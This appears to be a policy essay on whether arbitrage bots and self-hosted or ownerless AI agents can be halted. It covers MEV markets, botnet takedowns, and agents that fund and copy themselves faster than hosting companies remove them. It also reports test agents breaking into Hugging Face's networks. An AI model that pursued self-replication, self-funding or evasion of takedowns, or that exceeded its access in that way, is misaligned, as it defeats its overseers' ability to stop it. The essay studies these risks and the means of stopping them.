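Arbitrage bots have traded for years on networks that anyone can use, and no one has been able to halt all of them. But the people who set a network's fees and transaction-ordering rules have changed how the bots behave. Much of the profit goes to a few firms that need accounts at ordinary exchanges, so a large part of this market is easier to stop than it looks.

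### A trade between two pools

Suppose two pools, A and B, each hold 1,000 ether and $3 million, so the price of ether in both is $3,000. As described earlier, the amount of ether multiplied by the amount of dollars stays constant in each pool. A customer buys 20 ether from pool B for $61,224. Pool B now holds 980 ether and $3,061,224, so its price rises to $3,124, while the price in pool A is still $3,000.

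A bot can buy 10 ether from pool A and sell them to pool B. Ignoring fees,

cost in pool A = $3,000,000 × 10 ÷ (1,000 − 10) = $30,303

proceeds in pool B = $3,061,224 × 10 ÷ (980 + 10) = $30,921

The bot makes $618, and the price in both pools ends up at $3,061, which leaves no profit for a second bot. Researchers call this cyclic arbitrage because it starts and ends with the same currency. The bot puts both trades in one transaction. If the sale would no longer cover the purchase, the bot's smart contract cancels both trades, and the bot loses only the network fee.

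The $618 goes only to the first bot that trades after the customer, so bots will pay for that place in the block. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. The bots that look for MEV, or the people who run them, are called searchers. Some MEV comes at a customer's expense. In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before a customer does, which raises the price the customer pays, and sells immediately afterward.

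### From the searcher to the block

Every 12 seconds, Ethereum randomly selects a validator, one of the computers that maintain its record, to propose the next block. Most validators get a finished block from a specialist company called a builder. In the example, the searcher sends its trade to one or more builders and offers part of the $618 for a place right after the customer's purchase. Each builder assembles a block and sends the validator a bid to propose it, through an intermediary called a relay. The validator signs the highest bid, and the relay then publishes the block. If the searcher pays the builder $500 and the builder bids $450 of that, the searcher keeps $118, the builder keeps $50 and the validator receives $450.

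Base has one sequencer instead of competing builders. The sequencer generally puts transactions with higher fees first. Since July 2025 it has done this in Flashblocks, which divide each two-second block into ten slices of 0.2 seconds. Outsiders can't see pending transactions on Base. Solana has no public waiting area either, and its users send transactions straight to whichever validator is producing the current block. According to *Boost+* (2026), Solana also has Blockspace Assembly Markets, a system that filters and orders transactions inside TEEs.

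### Ordinary programs

Language models probably play little part in these trades, though they may have helped to write the bots' code. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes a typical bot on Base, whose transaction reads prices from dozens of pools, trades if it finds a profitable route, and otherwise ends. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) traces one trade in which a bot swapped 0.128 ether for USDC and back again, gaining 0.0000325 ether, or about 10 cents. Such trades need only arithmetic, and a language model would usually be too slow to compete in slices of a fifth of a second.

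The bots are therefore good evidence about automated markets that anyone can enter. They show how many programs enter when there is money to be made, whether those programs crowd out other users, and what makes them leave. They also have some of the independence of a self-hosted agent. Each one signs with its own key, and the contract that carries out its trades is on the blockchain, where no hosting company can delete it.

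Arbitrage bots can help predict how AI agents would respond to fees and competition, but they are poor evidence of how agents would fail through bad judgment. An arbitrage contract can check its profit before it commits to a trade, and a persuasive message won't change the result. An agent that buys a summary of social-media posts can't check its quality as easily, and the agent may share a flaw with every other agent that runs the same weights.

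### Hundreds of failures for each success

*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* measures, in gas, how much computing capacity these bots use. The table shows the paper's estimates for the first quarter of 2025 and the share of attempts that led to a trade between August 2023 and May 2025.

| Network | How it orders transactions | Cyclic arbitrage's share of gas | Attempts that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
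| Ethereum | Builders compete for each block | Small | 95.8% |
| Arbitrum | Mostly by arrival time | 7% | 52.6% |
| Base | Mostly by fee | 51% | 6.3% |
| Optimism | Mostly by fee | 55% | 12% |

The bots used more than half of the gas on Base and Optimism but paid only 23% and 17% of the fees, respectively. Flashbots examined one bot on Base that made about 350 failed attempts for every success. It used about 132 million units of gas per success, while a simple arbitrage needs about 200,000. Flashbots also reports that MEV bots take up 40% of Solana's blockspace. Flashbots develops the kind of auction it recommends as a remedy, so it benefits if the problem looks large. However, its figure for Base (56% of gas in February 2025) is close to the one in the table.

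A failed attempt is usually a way of checking prices. Because a searcher on Base can't see pending transactions, it doesn't know that a customer's purchase is about to move a pool's price. Once the purchase appears in a published block, another bot may already have taken the profit. But a transaction can include conditions, so the searcher sends one that checks prices when it runs, and keeps sending more. Wu and Öz compare the searcher to someone who knows that a collector will pay $500 for a book and that a shop will sell it for $400. Instead of waiting for the shop's website to update, that person keeps asking whether the book has come in. Repeated attempts pay as long as

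chance of success × profit from a success > cost of an attempt

Low fees make this possible even when the chance of success is tiny. Using 132 million units of gas would cost about $1.86 at the median price such bots paid on Base in early 2025, with ether at $3,000. Flashbots's example of a successful trade earned only 12 cents, so this bot presumably made much more on some other trades. Flashbots adds that searchers could not bid directly for the place right after a particular customer's trade, so the main way to improve their odds was to send more attempts.

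Wu and Öz found 21.4 million successful arbitrages and 985.6 million failed attempts on Base between June 2025 and February 2026. Probing bots, which search many pools from within their transactions, made 23% of the successful trades and about 95% of the failed attempts. In most weeks, only 30 to 50 of them were active, and together they failed about 20 million times a week. Targeted bots, which choose a route before sending a transaction, succeeded 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 4.6% for probing bots.

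Gas also measures computation, not money, and successful arbitrages used only 1.31% of Base's gas over those nine months. A network can therefore be full of bots while very little value is traded, which is another reason to measure the unhalted share by value.

### Why the bots don't fill the network

*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) explains what limits these failed attempts, which it calls spam. Its model assumes that anyone can start a bot, and that new bots keep joining until the average attempt only just pays for itself. Together, the bots then spend about as much on fees as there is to win.

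A simplified version shows why the share levels off. Suppose that ordinary users consume *Q* units of gas, that each unit creates *k* dollars of arbitrage profit, and that gas costs *g* dollars a unit. The bots spend about *k* × *Q* dollars, which buys *k* × *Q* ÷ *g* units of gas. Their share of all gas is

(*k* × *Q* ÷ *g*) ÷ (*Q* + *k* × *Q* ÷ *g*) = *k* ÷ (*g* + *k*)

*Q* cancels out, so the bots' share of gas stays the same as the network grows, as long as capacity grows with demand. If *k* is a third of *g*, bots use 25% of the gas. Doubling the gas price would cut that to about 14% if ordinary users didn't change their behavior.

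Spam's share of gas can still rise a long way before it levels off. Base expanded its capacity after a March 2024 upgrade made it cheaper to run. By June 2025, spam was using 184 times as much gas as before the upgrade, while other activity was using 11.4 times as much. The leveling off also depends on profits growing in step with ordinary trading. Wang, Saraf and colleagues found that they nearly did on Base, but that profits grew faster than trading on Arbitrum, which in the simplified version would keep pushing the share up.

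The assumption of free entry is doubtful too. Flashbots traced the profits and found that two operators were behind more than 80% of the spam on Base, which suggests that new competitors struggle to enter. Spam would still have a limit, though probably a lower one than the model predicts, because operators with little competition can stop before their last attempts only break even.

### Could anyone stop the largest searchers?

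Trades between a decentralized exchange and a centralized one, such as Binance, are even more concentrated. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* estimates that 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million from 7.2 million such trades on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025. Three of them (Wintermute, SCP and one the researchers nicknamed Kayle) took $170.8 million, or 73%. By early 2025 their share was about 90%. The researchers couldn't see the centralized-exchange half of each trade, so they assumed that each searcher completed it at the moment that was typically most profitable for that searcher. The estimates are therefore upper bounds.

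The trades totaled $241.7 billion, about 4,600 times the total Hodge counted on x402. Searchers reuse the same money many times, but simple bots still move far more than AI agents spend through x402.

In practice, this part of the market can be halted. Every searcher needs an account at a centralized exchange, which can close it. Wintermute is a well-known trading firm, so a court could order it to stop. Builders could also refuse a searcher's trades. Rated's *PBS Landscape* shows that in June 2026 the three largest, Titan, BuilderNet and Quasar, produced 96% of the blocks that builders supplied. Another builder or a validator might include a refused transaction a little later. That delay wouldn't matter for an ordinary payment, but by then another searcher would have taken the arbitrage.

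Stopping those three searchers wouldn't necessarily stop the trading, because the price gaps would remain and others could trade on them. Kayle itself was a minor searcher until about June 2024. Smaller bots can appear even faster. When two new tokens launched on Base in September 2025, 504 probing bots were active within four weeks, and 464 of them were seen only in that period. Trading against a centralized exchange takes more capital, fast connections and an account, so replacements would probably take longer to appear there.

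Customers also switch builders when their builder changes how it operates. Beaverbuild, once one of the two largest builders, helped found BuilderNet, a network that shares transactions among builders, and later moved most of its block building there. The investment firm Greenfield found in Rosenmayr and Samadi's *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* (2026) that many of the searchers and trading services that had supplied Beaverbuild switched to Titan instead of following it to BuilderNet. Greenfield discloses there that it has invested in Titan's parent company, but Titan's share of blocks is public.

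A halt aimed at named firms would probably remove most of the trading between centralized and decentralized exchanges for a while. It would affect cyclic arbitrage much less, because that needs no exchange account.

### Changing the rules instead of halting the bots

A network can also make the bots' strategies less profitable without anyone identifying their owners. Base has tried three ways of doing this.

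In June 2025 it cut its target for gas per block from 70 million to 50 million. Over the next 30 days, spam fell by 34%, but other activity fell by 24%, so the cut also hurt ordinary users considerably.

Flashblocks came in July and turned one auction every two seconds into ten shorter ones. Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, compared 3,032 searchers with 8,053 equally active addresses that didn't compete for arbitrage. Relative to that second group, the searchers' fees per unit of gas fell by an amount equal to 59% of their earlier average. Their model explains why shorter auctions attract lower bids:

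value of an arbitrage = *c* × volatility² × length of the auction + *J*

Here *c* depends on the pool, and *J* is the value created by sudden price jumps. A shorter auction gives prices less time to drift apart, so there is less to bid for, but *J* remains however short the auction is. The estimate would be less reliable if something else that summer had changed all fees by the same percentage, because the comparison group already paid almost nothing.

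Flashblocks also changed which bots were active. Each early slice allows only limited computation, which puts bots that check dozens of pools at a disadvantage. According to Wu and Öz, probing bots fell from 63.1% of active bots in the four weeks before the change to 25.1% in the four weeks after. But failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million. The remaining probing bots checked fewer pools per attempt, and each made more than four times as many attempts as before.

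These remaining bots also bid more than before, which seems to conflict with the fall in fees that Anchuri and colleagues found. The two studies probably cover different bots. Anchuri and colleagues included only searchers that had at least 20% of their transactions revert, meaning they were canceled partway through. Most failed probes check prices, find nothing and end normally without reverting, so the sample likely left out most probing bots.

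Base's third measure was a minimum fee, introduced in December 2025 and raised to 25 times its initial level by February 2026. Probing bots fell from 22.0% to 8.4% of active bots over that period. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure*, a summary of the work by Wang, Saraf and colleagues, reports that spam's share of gas dropped from around 26% to below 9%. Trading also slumped in late December, so it is hard to say how much of these declines the fee caused. In the discussion of their study, Wu and Öz agreed that raising the price of computation another tenfold would remove about 95% of the remaining spam. They also warned that more targeted bots might then compete for the same trades, and that the losers' transactions would still fail.

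Other networks can adjust their rules too. Arbitrum voted in September 2026 to order transactions by fee, in rounds of an eighth of a second that it can later lengthen or shorten. But a fee of a fraction of a cent deters only activity that earns very little per attempt. It would not stop an agent trying to sell $10,000 of ether before the price fell further.

Hiding customers' orders has had mixed effects. On Ethereum, many wallets send trades privately to builders, where sandwich bots can't exploit them. Hidden orders also protect customers on Base, but they are one reason searchers there probe blindly. Flashbots proposes letting searchers see pending trades inside a TEE that allows them to trade after a customer but not before. Searchers would bid openly for the spot after the customer.

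Any effect of prosecutions is hard to find. In 2024 US prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud for taking about $25 million from sandwich bots by exploiting a relay, and a jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025. The bots' operators were the alleged victims, so the case was unlikely to discourage them. Grieve and Seira (2025) argue in *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets* that MEV lacks the intent that securities fraud requires. They wrote for the investment firm Paradigm, which has an interest in the answer, and their argument doesn't settle the law.

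### What Ethereum's circuit breaker does

Ethereum has a circuit breaker, but unlike a stock exchange's, it doesn't suspend trading. When the network becomes very unstable, the software that validators run automatically stops accepting blocks from outside builders, and validators assemble their own. Validators can't tell whether builders or relays are causing the trouble, so the software cuts off both as a precaution.

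*How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) examines what happened when the circuit breaker tripped on December 4, 2025. A bug in Prysm, one of the programs that validators use, had knocked nearly all the machines running it offline. At the worst point, more than 30% of the 12-second slots had no block. By 3:22 a.m. UTC, validators had stopped asking relays for blocks, although the bug had nothing to do with relays or builders. Over the next four hours or so, or about 1,300 slots, validators built 377 blocks themselves.

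Customers could still trade. MetaMask, a popular wallet, normally sends more than 99% of its users' swaps through private channels that only builders can take trades from. During the outage it sent them through the public waiting area instead. Sandwich bots would usually have attacked many of these trades, but most of these bots also rely on builders to keep the parts of an attack together and in the right order, so sandwich attacks fell sharply. Data Always found only three attacks on MetaMask users, who lost an estimated $49, of which the bots kept $4.51.

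Arbitrage was harder during the outage, so price gaps built up between pools and centralized exchanges. The backlog was smaller than Data Always expected, probably because prices moved little at that hour. It could have been much larger during a crash. Data Always also thinks the sandwich bots would have gone back to bidding for places in the public waiting area if the outage had lasted longer.

The breaker cut off a few companies that nearly every searcher relied on, and harmful trading fell for a few hours without anyone having to find the bots. This is a small precedent, from a quiet night, for slowing a market that can't be halted. But the cutoff also slowed the bots that keep prices in line.

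### Do the bots steady a falling market?

Arbitrage makes a fall shallower in one place and spreads it to others. Suppose a customer sells 20 ether to pool B instead of buying them. Pool B's price drops from $3,000 to $2,884, nearly 4%. A bot then buys ether there and sells it to pool A until both prices are $2,941, about 2% below where they started. Pool B has recovered half its loss, but pool A's price has fallen even though none of its own customers sold. Someone whose loan depends on pool A's price is worse off because of the bot.

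Liquidations are more likely to make a fall worse. On a lending protocol, a borrower might deposit 5 ether worth $15,000 and borrow $11,000 in USDC. Suppose the contract lets anyone repay the loan once the debt exceeds 80% of the deposit's value, which happens when ether falls below $2,750. A bot repays the $11,000 and receives ether worth 5% more, or 4.2 ether, which its operator will usually want to sell right away.

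If 100 borrowers had the same loan, bots would sell 420 ether. In a pool that held 10,000 ether, the new price would be

$2,750 × (10,000 ÷ 10,420)² = $2,533

This would trigger the liquidation of every loan with a threshold between $2,533 and $2,750, and so on. Sales like these added to the crash of October 2025. Arbitrage bots would counter the fall by buying the cheap ether and selling it elsewhere, but this helps only while prices in other markets hold up.

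There is little evidence on whether arbitrage bots do more to calm turbulent markets or to destabilize them. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* found that the number of arbitrage trades on Base and Optimism rose when ether's price became more volatile from one day to the next. On Arbitrum the link wasn't statistically clear. Bots therefore seem to be busiest in turbulent markets, but that would be true in either case. Flashbots has argued that searchers' arbitrage and liquidations make these markets possible.

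Halting the liquidation bots wouldn't be safe either. A halt would prevent some forced sales, but if nobody repaid the example loan and ether fell below $2,200, the deposit would be worth less than the debt. The borrower would then have no reason to repay, and the lenders would lose money that an earlier liquidation could have saved.

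## Who can stop a self-hosted agent, and how fast?

The owner of a self-hosted agent can switch it off within minutes of noticing a problem. If the owner refuses or is hiding, police and courts may need months or years to stop the agent, and sometimes they never succeed. If an agent had no owner, police would have nobody to arrest, but the agent would probably have to rent its computers, and the companies that rent them out could cut it off.

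| Operator | Who can act | How | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and willing | The operator | Stops the program and moves the money | Minutes, once the operator notices |
| Known but unwilling | Courts and police | Court orders, arrest, seizure of the machine | Days to months, or never if the operator's country won't cooperate |
| Unknown | Investigators first, then courts and police | Tracing payments and network connections | Months to years, or never |
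| None | Companies that host the agent or sell it services | Closing accounts, deleting copies | Hours to days for each copy, possibly never for all of them |

### An owner who wants to stop it

Switching off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Its payments are final, an order it left on an exchange can still go through, and if it borrowed against ether, the loan stays open but is no longer monitored. A careful owner also has to cancel the order and repay the loan, which in a falling market may mean selling. If the only copy of the wallet's key is in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the owner can stop the agent but may not get the money back.

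Whoever runs an agent can still stop it when its identity is tied to a blockchain. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent whose weights are calculated from its private key. A test version of the Solana blockchain checks the weights at every step and rejects the step if they don't match. The agent ran on a single host machine for 2.36 days, with two restarts. Suzuki acknowledges that the machine's operator could still halt or seize the agent.

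Noticing that an agent needs to be stopped can take much longer than stopping it. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's networks between July 11 and 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the agents never copied their weights off OpenAI's computers. Somebody could therefore have cut the power as a last resort. OpenAI was about as able to stop its agents as any operator could be, but it didn't learn that it needed to until a week after the attack ended.

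Owners may also put off acting after someone warns them. In 2014, Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of servers that still had Heartbleed, a serious security flaw. *The Matter of Heartbleed* reports that about a week later, 39.5% of the warned operators had fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of those not yet warned. Stopping a program is easier than repairing a server, so agents' owners might respond faster. But an owner whose agent is trying to get out of a losing position has a reason to let it finish. Many agents would probably still be running days after a public appeal to switch them off.

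### An owner who hides or refuses

A court can order a known owner to stop an agent, and police can take the computer. To find an unknown owner, investigators need something that links the agent to a person, such as an internet connection or an account at an exchange. Investigators can sometimes identify the holder of a blockchain address when that person exchanges crypto for ordinary money (Marino and Juels, 2026, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*). An agent that earns and spends only ether gives them fewer chances to do this.

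Botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, give some idea of how long it might take to stop a self-hosted agent. One of them, Emotet, infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the US Justice Department. German police began investigating it in August 2018, and more than two years later, in January 2021, police in several countries jointly seized its servers. That April, they used Emotet's own update system to remove it from infected machines. The botnet returned in November, about ten months after the seizure. By March 2022, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected computers, or 8% of the earlier figure, though the two counts cover different lengths of time.

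The second case is Glupteba, a botnet that had infected about a million Windows computers when Google acted against it in December 2021. Its operators could publish the address of a replacement server on the Bitcoin blockchain, where no company could delete it. Google worked with hosting companies to take down servers and sued two men in Russia it accused of running the botnet. Google later reported that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%. But the security firm Nozomi Networks found that a new Glupteba campaign began in June 2022, six months after the takedown.

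In both cases the takedown was quick and removed most of the botnet, but people who were still free rebuilt it. A six-month pause would be more than enough to interrupt a cascade that lasts hours or days. But police can't spend two years investigating after the cascade has started, so they would have to know beforehand which agents to stop.

Defenders can attack the channel through which a botnet's operator sends commands to thousands of machines. A self-hosted agent has no such channel, because it gets its instructions from a model on the same machine. But a botnet's operator can lose thousands of machines and carry on, while the owner of one agent on one computer loses it as soon as police find the building. A thousand independent owners would be much harder to stop, because police would need to find each of them.

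### Tornado Cash, where the code had no operator

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Users deposit ether in fixed amounts and later withdraw it to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the ability to change the main contracts. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds.

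Within days of the sanctions on Tornado Cash, Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses, GitHub took down the code, and two large RPC providers stopped forwarding requests to the contracts. Chainalysis found that the money going into Tornado Cash fell by 68% over the next 30 days. But the contracts kept working, and deposits picked up again before the sanctions ended. Some block builders and validators refused Tornado Cash transactions, but others accepted them. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that the average wait for these transactions rose from about 16 seconds in August 2022 to 29 seconds in November.

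In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its power to block the property of foreign persons, because contracts that nobody can change or control aren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the two more serious charges.

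The ruling probably gives AI agents less protection than it gives smart contracts, because it depended on the wording of one sanctions law and on nobody being able to alter the contracts. An agent runs on a computer that somebody owns, and a court can order the computer seized even if it can't identify the agent's operator. The ruling would matter more for contracts an agent leaves behind. Marino and Juels describe an agent that is told to increase its holdings and does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. If police shut down the agent, the contract could still take money from new victims.

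### An agent with no owner

The most ordinary ownerless agent would be one that somebody forgot about or left running when they died. On a home computer, it would keep running without needing to earn anything until the machine broke or somebody stopped paying for electricity.

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties: it works without human supervision, gets and spends the money it needs to keep running, can move or copy itself to other computers, and adapts when conditions change. They also describe four levels of progress toward such an agent.

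| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | The sponsor |
| 2. Self-funding | Earns enough to cover its costs | The sponsor, or the company that hosts it |
| 3. Replicating | Starts copies of itself on other computers | Several companies, if they remove copies faster than new ones appear |
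| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its own methods and code | The same companies, though the agent may find ways around them |

An agent might get onto this path without anyone planning it. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian account of a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes three ways this could happen. Someone might tell the agent to survive, give it a task that never ends, or give it a goal that it decides it can best achieve by staying running. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that some people, a few of them wealthy, have told him they plan to release such agents deliberately.

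An agent at Levels 2 to 4 usually isn't self-hosted, because it has no premises and has to rent computers or break into them. If it rents, the hosting company can refuse service, and most hacked home computers don't have enough memory to run a capable model. In that respect, companies can halt an ownerless agent more easily than an ordinary one running in somebody's office.

### Could it pay its own way?

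Qu and colleagues say that an agent reaches Level 2 when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Take an agent that sells summaries of social-media posts for three cents each. Suppose that each attempt takes 10,000 output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 0.28 cents at the price given earlier (ignoring the charge for input), and one cent's worth of search data. Settling the payment on Base costs another 0.16 cents if the agent pays the fee itself. If one attempt in five fails, the agent makes 1.25 attempts for every sale, which adds 0.32 cents. Each sale then costs

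0.28 + 1.00 + 0.16 + 0.32 = 1.76 cents

and leaves 1.24 cents. With a small rented server at $10 a month, the agent needs about 806 sales a month to break even. That sounds achievable, but few sellers have come close. The $3.96 that the median paid address in Coinbase's catalog had received would be 132 of these sales.

This agent also depends on whichever company hosts the model. To run its own copy of a model like Kimi K2.6, it would need a server with eight H200 chips. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server would cost $17,280 for 30 days. The agent would no longer pay separately for inference, so it would keep 1.59 cents from each sale and need about 1.09 million sales a month to cover the rent. Its revenue would then be nearly $33,000, three times Hodge's upper estimate of what all agents together spent through x402 in a typical month of 2026. With a smaller model that runs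 on one H200, the agent would still need about 136,000 sales a month.

Larger jobs could pay better. On a $200 freelance job, the agent covers its inference if

chance of success × $200 > cost of an attempt

AISI estimated that a long task using up to 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. To cover its inference costs, the agent would need to succeed on 23% of tasks with GLM-5.2 or 0.6% with DeepSeek. With DeepSeek it could therefore break even while failing almost every time, but customers would presumably stop hiring it, and freelance platforms can close the account of a seller with many complaints.

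There is little evidence on how much agents can earn. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, of which the best agents completed about 2.5% in late 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is out of date. Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post by the person who built it. That would pay for a small server many times over, but not for the eight-chip one, which costs $4,032 a week.

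Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow niche, or only some of the time. That's a fair answer to the claim that self-funding is impossible, but if one agent finds such a niche, others can copy it. Ball expects this competition to push pay for online piecework down to roughly what the agents cost to run. Ball suggests, as do Qu and colleagues, that some agents would turn to crime because it can pay better. Crime would also give police and hosting companies more reason to look for them.

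### Copies against takedowns

An agent at Level 3 survives as a group if its copies appear faster than anyone removes them. Suppose there are 100 copies, each starts a new one every ten days on average, and a copy lasts five days before a hosting company deletes it. The rates are then 0.1 and 0.2 per copy per day, and after 30 days the expected number left is

100 × e^((0.1 − 0.2) × 30) ≈ 5

If companies took 20 days to find each copy, the removal rate would be 0.05 per day and the same 100 copies would grow to about 448. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly hosting companies act, which they can improve.

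The calculation assumes that copies disappear one at a time. But a company that finds one copy can search its servers for others like it. If all the copies share a USDC wallet, a single freeze stops all of them from spending the money in it. Copies selling the same service also compete with one another, so each new one makes it harder for the rest to cover their costs.

Microsoft raced the operators of TrickBot, another botnet, in the same way in October 2020. Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 main servers they had identified. The operators added 59 more, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of those, all in about a week. But the operators kept going, and a year later TrickBot helped spread the new version of Emotet.

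Self-replication tests measure whether a model could set up copies of itself without help. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the separate steps of replication in controlled settings. The best models at the time managed many of the steps but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later that year, AISI said that success rates on such tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Newer models would probably do better still. The tests don't measure whether a copy could keep paying for its server for months or avoid a hosting company that was looking for it, which may be harder.

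Programs much simpler than AI agents can already reproduce. Suzuki describes an Ethereum smart contract, created by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, that sold digital artworks to pay for copies of itself. No hosting company can delete a contract like that, but it stops spreading when people stop buying the artworks, and a smart contract is far too limited to run a language model.

Qu and colleagues expect early self-sovereign agents to share their income with their developers, through a shared wallet or by sending them part of any surplus. This would give developers a reason to build the agents, but it would leave a trail of payments to a person. Many agents that seem ownerless would therefore have a hidden owner.

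They also consider the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents, and reply that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is a strong reply when the risk is a single dangerous agent. But the unhalted share measures prevalence, so on that question they concede most of the objection.

### Spending limits

Marino and Juels worry about three effects of giving agents crypto. Nobody may be able to block a harmful payment, investigators may be unable to trace it to a particular agent, and smart contracts can guarantee payment to strangers who help with a crime. Among other safeguards, they ask for spending limits, approval by more than one key-holder, and kill switches in contracts that agents create. Spending limits fit well with slow response times, because

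largest possible loss = daily limit × days until someone stops the agent

A smart-contract wallet can enforce a daily spending limit on an agent without a company's involvement. If the limit were $100 a day, an agent that ran for nine days before anyone noticed could lose at most $900. But someone has to set the limit up beforehand, and an owner who wants an agent that nobody can restrain won't do that.

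The circuit breaker that Allen and colleagues suggest has the same weakness. They argue more broadly that developers rely too much on training models to behave, and that agents with access to money need protections in the systems around them. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, but say researchers still have to work out which of these threats are realistic. Juels edited their survey and co-wrote the paper with Marino, so the two publications aren't independent endorsements.

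### Identities instead of a ban

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier. Most identifiers would lead back to a responsible person, but agents without an owner could also do business as long as they obeyed the law. If one committed a crime, legitimate businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen. Ball prefers this to a ban, which he compares to the War on Drugs, because an agent that can't work legally has nothing to lose by turning to crime. He would let people speak anonymously online, but not rent large amounts of computing anonymously.

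*AI agents, we're going to need to see some ID*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is considering part of this idea, cryptographically verifiable digital passports for agents.

An identifier restrains an agent only when the other party checks it. Cloud companies and merchants could check identifiers, and an ownerless agent that rents its computers would find those checks hard to avoid. Two self-hosted agents that pay each other in ether could ignore identifiers entirely, and nobody could freeze their money. Criminals could also use stolen identities or pay people to register agents for them. The blockchain registries described earlier show that identifiers are of little use if anyone can create thousands of them.

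Ball also considers attaching the identifier to a model instead of an individual agent. Serious crimes by some agents could then get every ownerless agent using that model blacklisted. He thinks this would encourage the AI systems that help develop new models to make those models behave well. It would work poorly for open-weight models, because anyone could retrain a copy to commit crimes and get everyone else's copies blacklisted. It would also be hard to prove which model an agent was running. Suzuki's method can prove this, but his agent's network has 416 weights, while the models in this comparison have billions.

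One reader of Ball's essay objected that knowing who is accountable doesn't show whether the agent's decision was right. Another rejected his claim that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, saying it excuses the companies building them. Ball doubts that the United States could build the system. He thinks a government-led effort would probably fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification, and he doesn't know who else would lead one.

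Even a registry that listed only a working phone number for each agent's owner might help in an emergency. Someone could reach the owners willing to cooperate in minutes, instead of first having to find out who they were.

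## Which infrastructure can even a self-hosted agent not avoid?

An agent on its owner's computer still needs electricity and an internet connection, and if it pays in ether it also needs the computers that run Ethereum. Power and internet companies could stop it, but they mostly can't tell it apart from their other customers. Stablecoin issuers and exchanges can single out a wallet, but an agent can avoid them, at least for a while, if it holds ether and deals with others who accept ether. Issuers and exchanges can therefore mainly reach agents that companies could have stopped anyway.

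### Power, chips and the internet connection

Most buildings get their electricity from a single grid operator, which can cut off an address within hours, or within minutes if the meter has a remote switch. Solar panels and a battery could replace the grid for a small machine, since the 300-watt computer in the earlier cost example would use 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day. The operator can't recognize an agent because it measures only how much power a building draws. A 300-watt load could be a gaming computer, and the roughly 10 kilowatts that a server with eight H200 chips draws at full load could be an electric car charging. Somebody would have to give the operator the address, and police who had the address could go there themselves.

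AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of those in AI servers, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. But a refusal to sell would affect only future agents, because a chip already in a computer can work for years without anyone's permission.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows how slowly a government can act through hardware and power, even when the equipment is easy to find. Bitcoin runs on computers operated by miners, and about 75% of its computing power was in China before the ban began in May 2021, according to Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*. Local authorities enforced the ban over the following months, and the network's computing power took about seven weeks to reach its low point at the start of July, 51% below its peak. Bitcoin kept running on the remaining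 machines. Agents on laptops would be much harder to find than large mining halls, which use enormous amounts of electricity.

An internet provider can disconnect a customer within minutes, but many homes have a choice of several providers, counting mobile and satellite services. A provider can see which computers the agent contacts but usually not what it sends, because most traffic is encrypted. An agent that runs its model locally also sends no telltale requests to an AI company, and its connections to Ethereum look like those of anyone else who runs a node. Beyond the local provider, tens of thousands of separate networks pass traffic to one another. A network can refuse to carry another's traffic, but this cuts off whole companies or regions, and the national shutdowns that some governments can order are even less targeted.

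### Names, downloads and attestations

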